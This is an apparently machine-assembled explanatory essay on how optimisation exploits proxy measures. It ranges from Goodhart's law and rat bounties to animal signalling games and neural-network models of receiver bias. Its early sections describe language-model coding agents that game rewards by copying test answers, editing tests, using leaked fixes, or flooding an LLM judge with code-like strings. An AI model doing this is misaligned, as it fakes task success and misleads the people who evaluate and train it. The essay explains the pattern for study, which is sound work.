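# How optimisation exploits proxy signals, and when it rewards deception

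## Goals, proxies and signals

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning, and software companies use passed tests as a proxy for working software. Proxies cause trouble when they are optimised hard, because there are usually ways to raise the measure without serving its purpose, and some of these work by misleading whoever does the measuring. Economists have seen this problem in monetary policy, social scientists have seen it in schools and police departments, and biologists have seen a version of it in courtship displays. People who train computer programs by trial and error encounter it all the time.

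Suppose a developer wants a function that squares numbers. She trains a language model to write it and rewards the model whenever its code passes one automatic test, which checks that the function returns 4 when given 2. A function that squares its input passes, but so does one that doubles it or one that always returns 4. The goal is a function that squares, but the training rewards only the proxy, which is the test result. Training is the optimisation process here. It adjusts the model to make high-scoring code more likely, and optimisation pressure is how strongly it does so. Researchers call the system being trained a policy, meaning a rule that turns inputs (here the request) into actions or text (here the code).

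More tests would help, but a program can pass any finite list of tests by looking up stored answers, and many test suites are public. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents (language models that write and run code over many steps), grades some tasks with official suites that anyone can download, so an agent could copy the expected outputs into its program. The benchmark therefore adds altered tests whose answers the agent has never seen, such as cases for the Ethereum blockchain with changed account balances. It also runs the agent's code under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or write to the file that holds the reward.

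Agents can also pass by editing the tests or by finding the original programmers' fix in leaked project data, according to *The Verification Horizon* (2026). A fix copied that way may work well. But if the trainers wanted the reward to teach debugging, the agent did no debugging, and the training has strengthened its habit of looking for leaked solutions. This is usually called reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes as shortcuts that "satisfy the formal requirements of a task while violating its intended objective". Stricter mathematical definitions exist.

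Passing a test does not normally show how a model passed it. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this problem by changing a test in existing coding tasks so that it contradicts the written specification. For example, a line that required f(2) to equal 4 now requires 5. Code that follows the specification fails, so a model can pass only by prioritising the test over the instructions.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

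The best-known statement of the problem comes from central banking. In 1968 the economist Charles Goodhart went to the Bank of England, which asked him to find out whether it could predict the demand for money (how much money people and firms would hold) from national income and interest rates. Estimates he helped publish in 1970 suggested that it could. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used this result to argue for dropping its direct limits on bank lending. If the relationship was stable, changes in interest rates would be enough to control money growth.

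The new system began in 1971, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years. Broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than expected from incomes and interest rates. Goodhart's explanation is that the new rules had changed how banks behaved. They now competed for large deposits, and offered such good rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. Narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, kept its old relationship with incomes and interest rates. Similar breakdowns occurred in most developed countries, and the worst was almost always in the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

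Goodhart turned that observation into what he calls a jocular footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording as "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". This claim is narrower than the one that now goes by his name. Goodhart was writing about a correlation that a government uses to steer an economy, which can fail without any cheating, as it did when the banks responded to new rules.

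Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, was more interested in cheating. His law holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it monitors. One of his examples is a schooling experiment in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to how much they raised the test scores of children who had fallen behind. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions from the final test. They argued that they had delivered the agreed goal, a higher score on that test. Campbell still thought such tests might well be good indicators as long as teachers were teaching normally.

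*Building less-flawed metrics* credits Campbell with apparently finding the idea first. It roughly distinguishes Campbell's law, in which participants exploit a metric, from Goodhart's law, in which an inference fails because the rules have changed. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the slogan that most people now attribute to Goodhart, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", by reworking a line by Keith Hoskin. She was writing about the auditing of British universities in Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*.

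A measure does not always cease to be a good one when it becomes a target. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) collect cases from economics, neuroscience, ecology and machine learning, and stress that the proxy and the goal often diverge only partly. Their opening case is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid a bounty for rats, and later for rat tails. The officials could not continuously count the city's rats, and even a perfect count would not have shown whom to pay. But residents could collect the bounty by cutting off a rat's tail and letting the rat go, which left it free to breed. Some went further and farmed rats, which was a more efficient way to collect the money.

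According to John and colleagues, pressure on a proxy needs only two conditions: rewards or selection must depend on the proxy, and there must be ways to produce it that don't depend on achieving the goal. They suspect that complicated systems offer more of these alternatives, and that these often take less effort, though they acknowledge that the link with complexity still needs a rigorous test. The pressure doesn't require intent, because random variation will sooner or later produce an efficient way to raise the proxy, whatever it does to the goal.

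### Selection and gradient training

An evolutionary algorithm runs this kind of random variation on a computer. It starts with a population of candidate programs. A fitness function scores each one, the high scorers reproduce with small random changes, and the cycle repeats for many generations. When the candidates are neural networks, the method is called neuroevolution. If the developer with the squaring problem used an evolutionary algorithm, a candidate that always returned 4 would leave as many descendants as one that squared its input, because the algorithm doesn't check why a candidate scored well.

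Gradient training usually works on a single network, whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Calculus gives the direction in which to change each weight so that the score rises, and the computer repeatedly makes small changes to all of them. Unlike random mutations, these changes are directed. But a pass-or-fail test has no slope to follow, so reinforcement learning has the model produce many attempts, scores each one, and adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more probable. This also involves some variation and selection, among attempts instead of networks.

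The two approaches come closest in a method called evolution strategies. In the version that *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes, the computer takes the current weights θ and makes N copies, adding random noise to each. Copy n has weights θ + σεₙ, where εₙ is the noise and σ sets its size. Each copy earns a reward, which the method then rescales against the rest of the population to give r̂ₙ. In its simplest form the update is

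θ(new) = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ r̂ₙεₙ

with α as the step size. Noise that came with an above-average reward pulls the weights its way, and noise that came with a poor one pushes them back. The sum approximates a gradient, although nobody has computed one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) puts the contrast with ordinary training in terms of order: variation comes first and selection follows.

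The choice of optimisation method may affect how much reward hacking occurs. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to adjust all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, and report that this was less susceptible to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that evolution strategies favour weights that score well on average across many slightly altered copies of the model, so a trick that depends on one exact setting of the weights adds little to the score. Tricks that still work after small alterations would still be fully rewarded.

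Under either method, a behaviour has to occur before the process can favour it. A population of small random programs may take many generations to produce a useful trick. A language model may well produce the trick in its first attempts, because it has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including a good deal about cheating and persuasion.

### Signals, and two meanings of "deceptive"

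A function that returns 4 for every input is a poor one, but it looks correct if anyone checks only its answer for 2. Biologists have terms for behaviour that works through its effect on an observer. The signaller is the party whose behaviour carries information, and the receiver is the party that acts on it. A cue carries information by accident. For example, mosquitoes find people by the carbon dioxide in their breath, but people do not exhale it to attract mosquitoes. In contrast, selection or training shapes a signal for its effect on receivers, as with a peacock's tail.

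A cue can turn into a signal. Suppose a language model's longer answers happen to be its more careful ones, and the people who rate the answers notice. At first, length is a cue that an answer is careful. Once training rewards the answers raters like, it will make answers longer because raters favour length, whether or not the answers are also more careful. Length is then a signal, and it indicates care less reliably than it did as a cue.

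Functional deception is behaviour that selection or training has favoured because it misleads a receiver. That history distinguishes it from error, and no intention is required. A model that gives a wrong date because it never learned the right one has made a mistake. If it gives wrong dates in a confident tone because raters believed the confident ones and rewarded them, the behaviour is functionally deceptive. One useful test is whether a receiver who knew the truth would still have rewarded the behaviour.

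*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, describes an agent that learned to exploit its reward signal in training experiments. The reward came from an automatic checker that relied partly on another language model as judge. A successful run on the search tasks needed only one action that wrote something down. The agent learned to fill this action with strings representing increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to pass runs that should have failed. One can argue about whether the judge, as a machine, believed anything, but its verdict played the role of a belief. The researchers stopped the exploit by adding a check on the style of the output.

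Computer scientists also use "deceptive" in a different sense, for a fitness landscape where step-by-step improvements lead a search away from the best solution. Suppose a program searches for the best setting of ten switches by changing one at a time and keeping any change that raises the score. The score is the number of switches that are on, except that all ten off scores 11. If the program starts with five on, it turns on the other five and stops at 10, because turning any one switch off would lower the score. There may be no receiver to deceive, and the score may measure the goal perfectly, so the remedy is a better search method. A better search doesn't fix functional deception, where the highest-scoring option is the wrong one, because it finds that option sooner.

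### When a proxy rewards deception

Plenty of proxy gaming misleads no one. Campbell takes an example from the literature on Soviet industry, in which nail factories made only the largest nails because their targets were set in tons. The planners could weigh and inspect the nails, but their rule rewarded the wrong thing. The Hanoi tails did mislead, because each one passed for evidence of a dead rat. An agent that overwrites the file holding its reward resembles the nail factories, since it changes its score without misleading anyone. An agent that returns 4 every time is closer to the Hanoi case.

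A proxy rewards deception when the score depends on what an evaluator believes and the system being optimised can change that belief more easily than it can change the facts.

Whether honest work scores higher than faking quality depends partly on how much effort each takes. Suppose a point of real quality takes three units of effort, a point of apparent quality takes one, and six units are available. Honest work then earns two points, while faking earns six. If the evaluator detects half of the false points, faking still earns three on average. Honest work scores higher only if the evaluator detects more than two-thirds of the false points, or if real quality comes to take less effort.

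Economists and computer scientists have studied the same trade-off in people who face a scoring rule, such as job applicants. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) points out that some of the effort people put into a better score is real self-improvement rather than gaming, and works out when an evaluator can choose a rule that encourages self-improvement. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people can improve, which takes more effort but is certain to work, or manipulate their features, which takes less effort but is risky. Those just short of the pass mark manipulate. What the rest do depends on how much effort improvement takes, and if it takes enough, everyone who acts at all manipulates. Moving the pass mark changes who does what, but the overall pattern depends only on the relative effort and effectiveness of the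 two actions. If that carries over to machines, a stricter threshold will not by itself remove the incentive to deceive.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) develop a remedy of this type in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. They consider a prediction rule fitted to clean data and then applied to people who can alter their data at a known cost. For some forms of that cost, they can make the rule manipulation-proof by judging each candidate rule on the data people would produce in response to it.

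The word "known" does not carry over directly to training, because these models assume someone who weighs up the effort each behaviour takes and then chooses, and training contains no such person. The closest equivalent to that effort is how hard a behaviour is for the process to find, meaning how rarely it turns up among mutations or attempts and how many generations or updates it takes to become common. Nobody has a list of how hard different behaviours are to find. The condition still implies that deception has little to offer on an easy task, where the true answer is easy to find. If the policy cannot do the task and the evaluator cannot check it, a convincing appearance is the only thing left to reward.

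## Honest and false signals in animals (from the 1970s)

Biologists studied how animals fake signals of quality long before anyone trained a language model. A stag that sounds bigger than he is may win a contest without fighting, and a chick that begs harder than its siblings may get more food than it needs. Rival stags and parent birds cannot measure size or hunger directly, so they use the call as a proxy, and natural selection supplies the optimisation pressure.

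### From information to manipulation

Until the 1970s, most students of animal behaviour treated signals as shared information that helped both signaller and receiver. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs rejected this view in a 1978 chapter called "Animal signals: information or manipulation?". They argued that selection favours signallers that get receivers to do something useful to the signaller, whether or not the signal is true. For example, a male cricket's song brings a female to his burrow and saves him the work of searching for her, whether or not the trip is good for her.

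That chapter treated the receiver as rather passive. In a second version, published in 1984, Krebs and Dawkins added what they called mind-reading, the idea that selection also favours receivers that predict what a signaller will do next and discount its exaggerations. They expected an arms race that would make signals loud and repetitive, like advertising, where the two sides' interests conflict, but they expected signals to shrink to something like a whisper where interests agree, since nobody needs persuading.

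*Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size* (Pisanski and Reby, 2021) reports that most researchers now regard signalling between unrelated animals as selfish in this sense. But *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, 2012) explains that manipulation has a limit. If a signal is false often enough, selection favours receivers that ignore it. Producing the signal then brings no benefit, and the signalling system collapses.

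### The handicap principle

If signallers gain by exaggerating, why do receivers still listen? The Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi had offered an answer in 1975, called the handicap principle. He proposed that some signals are reliable because they are wasteful. A peacock's long train makes it harder for him to escape predators, so a male who survives with one is probably in good condition. This works only if the same train burdens a weak male more than a strong one, since otherwise weak males could gain just as much by growing it.

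The principle has some experimental support. *Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025) cites work on blue jays in which honesty persisted when signalling placed a heavy burden on the signaller and disappeared when the burden was light. Biologists still disagree about how much the principle explains, and Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó argued in 2020 that it is wrong.

A physical link between a signal and the trait it indicates can keep the signal honest, just as costs can. Larger animals usually have longer vocal tracts, which give their voices lower resonances, so a small animal can lower its resonances only so far. Biologists call a signal with this kind of link an index.

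### The Sir Philip Sidney game

John Maynard Smith, a British evolutionary biologist, turned Zahavi's idea into a game simple enough to work through by hand. He called it the Philip Sidney game, after the Elizabethan poet and soldier who, according to legend, lay wounded on a battlefield and gave his water to another wounded man.

One player, the donor, has water that it cannot divide. The other, the beneficiary, is either thirsty or healthy, and only the beneficiary knows which. It can signal or stay silent, and the donor then gives the water or keeps it. Suppose their chances of survival are as follows:

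- A donor who keeps the water survives for certain, and one who gives it away survives with probability U = 0.8.
- A beneficiary who gets the water survives for certain. Without it, a thirsty one dies and a healthy one survives with probability V = 0.7.
- Signalling lowers the beneficiary's chance of survival. If it gets the water, the reduction is c, the cost of the signal.

The players are relatives, so biologists score each one by inclusive fitness, which is its own survival plus r times the other player's survival. Here r is their relatedness, which is 0.5 for full siblings.

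Now suppose the donor gives only when it receives a signal. A healthy beneficiary that stays silent scores 0.7 for itself and 0.5 × 1 for the donor, which makes 1.2. If it lies, it gets the water and scores 1 − c for itself and 0.5 × 0.8 for the donor, or 1.4 − c. Lying therefore stops paying when

1.2 ≥ 1.4 − c, or c ≥ 0.2.

For any values of U, V and r, the condition is

c ≥ 1 − V − r(1 − U).

The first part, 1 − V, is what a healthy beneficiary gains from the water. The second part is the harm to the donor, scaled down by relatedness.

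At c = 0.2, each of the other choices also scores higher than its alternative. A thirsty beneficiary scores 1.2 by signalling and 0.5 by staying silent. A donor that receives a signal scores 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 by giving and 1 by keeping. A donor that receives no signal scores 1.35 by keeping and 1.3 by giving. Nobody gains by changing strategy alone, so honest signalling is an equilibrium.

Greater shared interest lowers the cost that honesty requires. If r rises to 0.6, the minimum cost falls to 0.18. (Above about 0.67, the donor would rather give water even to a silent, healthy relative, so the signal has no purpose.) Interests can also agree when the healthy beneficiary has little use for the water. With r back at 0.5 and V at 0.9, the water would add 0.1 to the beneficiary's survival, and the donor's loss, weighted by r, would equal that gain. The minimum cost is then zero, so even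 a cost-free signal can be honest.

Thirsty beneficiaries also lose 0.2 when they signal, but their loss does nothing to deter liars. If only false signals carried this loss, healthy beneficiaries would have the same reason to stay silent, and thirsty ones would be better off.

### The equilibrium without a signal

Honest signalling is not the only stable outcome. Suppose the donor always gives and the beneficiary never signals. The beneficiary now scores 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, thirsty or not, and a signal could only reduce that. The donor scores 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3. If it kept the water instead, its average score would depend on p, the probability that the beneficiary is thirsty, and would be 1.35 − 0.35p. Giving is better whenever p is above one in seven. The general condition is

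r > (1 − U) / (1 − V + pV).

If the beneficiary is thirsty half the time, both players do better without signalling than with honest signals at c = 0.2, which bring the beneficiary 1.2 and the donor an average of 1.275. So an honest signalling system can be stable and still leave both sides worse off than no signalling.

Maynard Smith's original analysis overlooked this outcome. Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann later described it in theory, but some models excluded it by assuming that a donor never gives without a signal. That assumption is reasonable for only some animals. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that some primates help care for others' young without being asked.

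They also tested the game with reinforcement learning. Two programs played 500 rounds against each other, choosing at random for the first 50 and then relying more and more on what had paid off. The beneficiary could stay silent, send a weak signal at a cost of 0.25 or send a strong one at 0.75, and the reward was inclusive fitness. With the best-performing learning settings, 1,000 repetitions for each set of values gave these results:

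| r | V | U | Beneficiary learned to stay silent | Donor's most common strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 83.3% of runs | always keep (97.1%) |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 46.1% of runs | always give (94.6%) |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 82.4% of runs | always give (48.2%) |

The beneficiary's most common strategy was silence in every row. The donor's most common strategy was unconditional giving in the two rows where the theory predicts it. In the last row, giving and keeping brought the donor similar scores, and it learned to alternate between them in 38.5% of runs.

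Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi overstate their result when they conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling. Their derivation compares the beneficiary's scores while holding the donor's action fixed, but a thirsty beneficiary gains a lot by signalling to a donor that gives only in response to signals. Their learners also had little chance to discover honest signalling. The probability of thirst was 0 or 1 throughout a run, so signals conveyed no new information, and the donor's choices depended on what both players had done in the previous round. The experiment shows that learners can find unconditional giving, but it doesn't test whether they would prefer it to honest signalling when need varies.

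The equilibrium still suggests a second way to deal with false signals. Instead of making lying disadvantageous to the signaller, a receiver can stop basing the reward on the signal, but this only works if it is willing to reward everyone.

### Why false signals persist

Many signals are easy enough to produce that some can be false, but receivers respond to them anyway. Whether they benefit from responding depends on how much they lose by ignoring a true signal. Suppose a monkey loses 1 unit of food when it runs from an alarm call, and 100 units on average when it ignores a call about a real predator. Running is the better choice if more than one call in a hundred is true. If the monkey lost only 2 units by ignoring a true call, more than half the calls would have to be true.

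Each additional false signal lowers the share of signals that are true, so false signals do best when they are rare. But if ignoring a true signal is dangerous enough, receivers should still respond even if most signals are false. Harmless species that copy the warning colours of poisonous ones benefit from this, since a predator that ignores the colours may attack a poisonous animal.

Tufted capuchin monkeys in Argentina's Iguazú National Park give a call known as a hiccup when they see a cat or a snake. Low-ranking monkeys also give it when a dominant monkey controls food they want. In field experiments, researchers hung platforms of banana pieces in the trees. When a monkey gave a false alarm, listeners often ran higher into the canopy, and the caller could then take the food. This is functional deception. Robots with very simple controllers later evolved misleading signals too.

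The capuchins are more likely to ignore hiccup alarm calls when competing over food than at other times. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt tested whether the monkeys can hear which calls are false. They found at most minimal acoustic differences between false alarms and calls provoked by a real or model predator. When they played false alarms away from contested food, monkeys reacted as often as they did to the other calls. So the monkeys probably rely on the situation rather than the sound. It is unclear whether they give the call a different meaning around food or just ignore all signals while competing.

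During competition, the monkeys flee less often but look around for danger about as often as before. This is sensible, because fleeing benefits a monkey that gives a false alarm, while looking takes little energy, doesn't require giving up the banana, and still helps protect them against a real cat.

Researchers can measure the effect of false signals in human voices by asking people to exaggerate their size. Pisanski and Reby recorded 20 men and 20 women speaking vowels normally, then trying to sound larger, then smaller. When speakers tried to sound larger, listeners overestimated men's height by an average of 3.4 cm and women's by 1.9 cm. Taller men still tended to sound taller, and the correlation between real and judged height was about as strong for exaggerated voices (0.48) as for normal ones (0.44). Exaggeration raised the height estimates without destroying the ranking, presumably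 because the vocal tract limits how much anyone can exaggerate.

The same listeners correctly classified voices as normal, exaggerated or reduced 51% of the time, against 33% by chance. This didn't help them when they judged height before thinking about deception. A second group decided whether each speaker was faking before estimating the speaker's height, and their errors were about half as large. A receiver may therefore be able to detect a false signal and still act on it, if nothing prompts it to check first.

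### Supernormal stimuli

Some fakes draw a stronger response than the real thing. Ethologists call these supernormal stimuli. In the mid-twentieth century the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that an oystercatcher would try to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than its own. Herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head.

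Preferences for unnaturally exaggerated stimuli are a side effect of rules that normally work well. A rule like "prefer the larger egg" would serve an oystercatcher well as long as larger eggs were healthier and none was larger than a bird could lay. Selection can act only on responses to things that receivers encounter. If a response keeps getting stronger beyond that range, selection has not corrected it, and the strongest response may be to an object that no honest signaller could produce.

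Human taste has a similar weakness. John and colleagues describe sweetness as the body's proxy for energy-rich food. The sweetener aspartame fits the receptor for sugar and tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar, so it provides the same sweetness with almost none of the energy. People who choose it to avoid calories are deliberately exploiting their own receptor, and they benefit because the sweetness no longer indicates energy.

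Tinbergen painted exaggerated stimuli for his birds, but natural selection can also produce them. A young cuckoo in a reed warbler's nest calls so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood, and its foster parents bring as much food as they would for a brood. When signals vary at random and the signallers that get a better response leave more offspring, selection is in effect searching for signals that exploit the receiver's rule for responding. In the 1990s biologists began to run this search on artificial neural networks.

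### Proxy failure as a general account

John and colleagues treat animal deception as one case of a general pattern they call proxy failure. In their terms, a peahen choosing a mate is a regulator, the peacocks she selects among are agents, their tails are the proxy, and healthy offspring are the goal. She needs a proxy because she can't see a male's quality directly or predict how his young will fare. She also has to rank the males, which means reducing everything she notices to a single scale.

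Many female birds and fish prefer redder males, using colour as a proxy for condition. The red often comes from carotenoid pigments, which many biologists consider an honest signal because they use up resources or are closely tied to metabolism. But some male fish make a different pigment that may take fewer resources, and some male birds have feather structures that intensify the colour without extra pigment. Females can't always tell the difference. In the Sidney game, this is like reducing the penalty for signalling from 0.2 to 0.1. A healthy liar would then score 1.3, against 1.2 for staying silent, so honesty would break down.

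Receivers can respond by demanding more of the signal or by adding a second test, and signallers can then find ways around either change. John and colleagues call this the proxy treadmill. One of their examples is pregnancy in primates. Mothers' bodies originally used a hormone as a sign that an early embryo was viable, and embryos evolved their own version of it. Embryos kept producing more of the hormone and mothers kept requiring more, while mutations made it last longer in the blood, and the quantities are now enormous.

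Peacock tails may have grown in a similar way, and long tails can persist even if they stop indicating health. The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher pointed out that a peahen who preferred short tails would have short-tailed sons whom other peahens would reject, so she does better to prefer long tails as the others do. The main limit on tail length comes from outside courtship, because predators eat males whose tails are too cumbersome.

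The journal published 20 commentaries with the article. In *The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals*, Harris (2024) asks when a treadmill should occur, given that established models predict stable, costly signals. He argues that it depends on three rates: how fast receivers change their preferences, how fast signallers invest more in the signal, and how fast the cost of producing the signal falls. Handicap models assume that receivers adjust quickly and that the cost of each extra bit of signal is fixed. If that cost falls faster than investment rises, even a costly signal will eventually inflate. If receivers adjust slowly, inflated signals last longer. Harris notes that researchers had not yet modelled the falling cost, so it is still unclear how common treadmills are.

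Another commentator, the biologist Peter Nonacs, denies that the peacock's tail is a failure. In his view, a peahen's true goal is to have as many grandchildren as possible. A healthy but drab son will father few offspring and a son with a splendid tail will father many, so the tail predicts how many grandchildren she will have. In their reply, John and colleagues accept this view as valid, but say that whether a proxy has failed depends on whose goal one has in mind. If predators on a neighbouring island kept tails short, the peafowl there would waste less energy and be fitter on average than the long-tailed population, even though each peahen in that population chooses well for herself.

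Pernu (2024) takes the same point further in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*. He describes two systems that each adjust to the other, and argues that whether the result counts as failure depends on the wider viewpoint an observer adopts. He would stop talking about goals and agents altogether. The reply is that a control system's target state is just a goal, and that the wider viewpoint isn't always the one that matters. For example, customers can reasonably call it a failure when a company profits by selling them something addictive.

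The objections weaken the account as biology, because evolution has no stated goal and biologists can usually find a goal that the signal serves. They matter less where somebody has chosen the goal in advance, as the officials in Hanoi did and the designer of a training process does.

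## Neural networks as receivers of false signals (1990s)

Tinbergen showed that some birds prefer fakes to the real thing, but he couldn't look inside a bird to see why. In the early 1990s Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak, two zoologists working in Sweden, used a small artificial neural network in place of a bird to study why females so often prefer males with exaggerated traits. Darwin had attributed this preference to a sense of beauty, but he didn't explain why females would have one.

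Enquist and Arak (1993), in *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, used a neural network to model how a female recognises a male. *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*, an article in the magazine Down To Earth, outlines the design. The network's input represented a male bird with a certain tail length, and the strength of its output represented the strength of the female's response. A procedure that mimicked natural selection then favoured networks that responded to long tails over short ones.

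Networks selected in this way also respond to shapes they have never been shown, and selection has not tested those responses. Enquist and Arak concluded that any recognition mechanism will have biases of this kind, and that these may be enough to explain exaggerated male traits. Unlike the handicap principle, this explanation doesn't require the traits to indicate good health. Arak and Enquist called the biases hidden preferences, since they have no effect until a male appears with a trait that triggers them.

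### A receiver with two weights

A receiver that only adds up measurements is enough to show how this works. Suppose a female notices the length of a male's tail, t, and the length of his crest, c, and responds with strength

response = a·t + b·c.

Males of her own species have a tail of 3 and a crest of 1. Males of a neighbouring species have a tail of 1 and a crest of 2. Selection favours females that respond with strength 5 to their own males and 0 to the neighbours, so

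3a + b = 5 and a + 2b = 0.

The only solution is a = 2 and b = −1. A female with these weights makes no mistakes about any male she normally meets.

Now a mutant male appears with a tail of 5 and no crest. Her response to him is 2 × 5 − 0 = 10, twice her response to a normal male. He differs from a normal male in the same way that a normal male differs from a neighbour, with 2 more units of tail and 1 less of crest. A rule that adds weighted measurements has to raise the response by the same amount both times. In a network with a middle layer of units between input and output, the response could level off after a tail of 3, but selection on normal males and neighbours alone does not favour networks that respond this way.

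Hidden preferences can also arise by chance. Suppose the female can see blue patches, but no male of either species has one. The weight on blue then never affects a response, so selection can't act on it and mutations can move it anywhere. If it has drifted to 4, the first normal male with a blue patch of size 1 gets a response of 9, but if it has drifted to −4, he gets 1 and probably leaves no offspring.

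Bullock (1997), in *Evolutionary Simulation Models*, attributes both explanations to Arak and Enquist: responses to stimuli outside normal experience are free to drift, and they may show peak shift. Peak shift is well known in animal learning. Pigeons that get food for pecking at a greenish light, but not at a slightly yellower one, later peck most at a light greener than the one that brought them food. The shift is larger when the two lights are harder to tell apart.

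The female in this example doesn't necessarily lose anything by choosing the long-tailed mutant. He belongs to her species, so she has recognised him correctly, and it is the ordinary males she passes over who lose. The signal can mislead her about something that matters only if males also differ in quality.

### Exploitation alongside honesty

Krakauer and Johnstone (1995) added that difference in *The evolution of exploitation and honesty in animal communication*. A University of Maryland lecture slide, *Neural network model*, outlines what is almost certainly their set-up. Senders vary in quality, and three-layer networks produce and receive their signals. Each signal has several dimensions, just as a bird's display might combine colour, length and movement. Receivers that find the best senders leave the most offspring. The researchers compared results with and without a cost for signalling.

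Costly signals stayed partly honest, so receivers got some real information from them, but senders could still benefit for a while by exploiting a bias. No single bias lasted long once senders began to use it. In the linear example, if many poor-quality males grew blue patches, females with a large weight on blue would choose worse mates, and selection would push that weight back towards zero. Meanwhile, the weights on features that no male yet had would keep drifting. In the simulations, selection and random drift constantly produced new preferences to replace the old ones.

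In the Sidney game, by contrast, a high enough signal cost deters every healthy beneficiary from lying. The beneficiary can only signal or stay silent, so the receiver has no unfamiliar messages to misjudge, whereas a signal with many dimensions allows many unfamiliar combinations.

When signalling carried no penalty, selection could not maintain honesty, and receivers quickly evolved to ignore signals altogether. The receivers' hidden preferences also shrank, leaving senders little to exploit, so Krakauer and Johnstone concluded that exploitation depends on honesty.

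A bias may last longer if it has another use. Bullock gives the example of a species that eats red prey and so has eyes that notice red quickly. A red male can get a female's attention, and a female who stopped noticing red would also miss food. Other biases last because they are side effects of something useful. In one species of cricket, the neurons that recognise song respond less to long tones, a trait that probably evolved to save energy or cope with changes in loudness. According to *A small, computationally flexible network produces the phenotypic diversity of song recognition* (2021), this also biases the crickets towards songs in which sound takes up a small share of the time.

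Later models examined why senders evolve costly exaggeration. Arak and Enquist (1995), in *Conflict, Receiver Bias and the Evolution of Signal Form*, found that the cost and form of signals depend on conflicts of interest among competing senders and between sender and receiver. Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *The evolution of signal form*, argue that faster learning by receivers can't explain why costly signals evolve unless the senders are related or the same pair meets repeatedly, presumably because a receiver that has learned from one sender's costly signal will respond to that sender's rivals too. A sender that exploits a receiver's bias gets the stronger response itself, and their simulations supported this as a route to costly exaggeration.

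### Túngara frogs

These models describe imaginary animals, so they can't show whether real receivers have the same biases. Steven Phelps and Michael Ryan tested this with the túngara frog. The male's call begins with a whine that falls from about 900 to 280 hertz in roughly a third of a second. He may add up to seven short bursts called chucks. The whine alone attracts females, and chucks make it more attractive, but chucks without a whine don't attract them.

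Phelps and Ryan (1998), in *Neural networks predict response biases of female túngara frogs*, evolved simple networks to recognise the species' own call, then compared their responses to many unfamiliar calls with those of real females. The networks' quantitative predictions of the females' responses were accurate and stable across several network designs. Selection had acted only on how well the networks recognised the species' own call, so much of a female's response to a strange call may be a by-product of recognising her own species.

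In Phelps and Ryan (2000), *History influences signal recognition*, networks with different histories of selection learned to recognise the túngara frog's call equally well but responded differently to novel sounds. Receivers that perform equally well on familiar signals can therefore have different hidden preferences. The closer a network's history was to the one biologists have reconstructed for the frog, the better it predicted the responses of real females.

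The frog results are stronger evidence than the tail model because the researchers could check the predictions against animals. The results show that real females have biases of the predicted kind, but not that male túngara frogs evolved their calls by exploiting those biases.

### Were the networks too simple?

In *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* (1995), Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford argued that their colleagues were drawing general principles of perception from models that couldn't support them. Very small networks, they wrote, may behave unlike real recognition systems in important ways. They doubted that the networks' responses to exaggerated signals closely matched peak shift or supernormal responses in animals. They also suspected that a preference for symmetry in some of the models came from how researchers had set them up.

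The first doubt is reasonable because the linear receiver's response rises without limit, so a crestless male with a tail of 50 would score 100. An animal with a peak shift responds most to a stimulus slightly beyond the rewarded one and less to anything more extreme. But some responses do keep rising, and the review *Endless forms of sexual selection* (2019) lists both peak shift and these open-ended responses as possible results of learning to tell two stimuli apart.

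In *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998) trained networks with several layers on the same tasks that animals had faced in published experiments, then tested them on new stimuli. The networks reproduced the animals' peak shifts and the effects of stimulus intensity. This largely answers the first doubt, at least for networks trained on realistic tasks.

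The suspicion about symmetry turned out to be right. It concerned a 1994 model in which Enquist and Arak evolved a network and a signal together. Bullock and Cliff describe the design and repeat the experiment in *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models* (1996). The network had a seven-by-seven grid of cells, each sensitive to red, green and blue. The cells fed 15 middle units, which fed one unit that gave a yes-or-no output. The signal was a five-by-five grid of coloured squares. It could appear in nine positions and four orientations a quarter turn apart, and the network had to distinguish it from other patterns.

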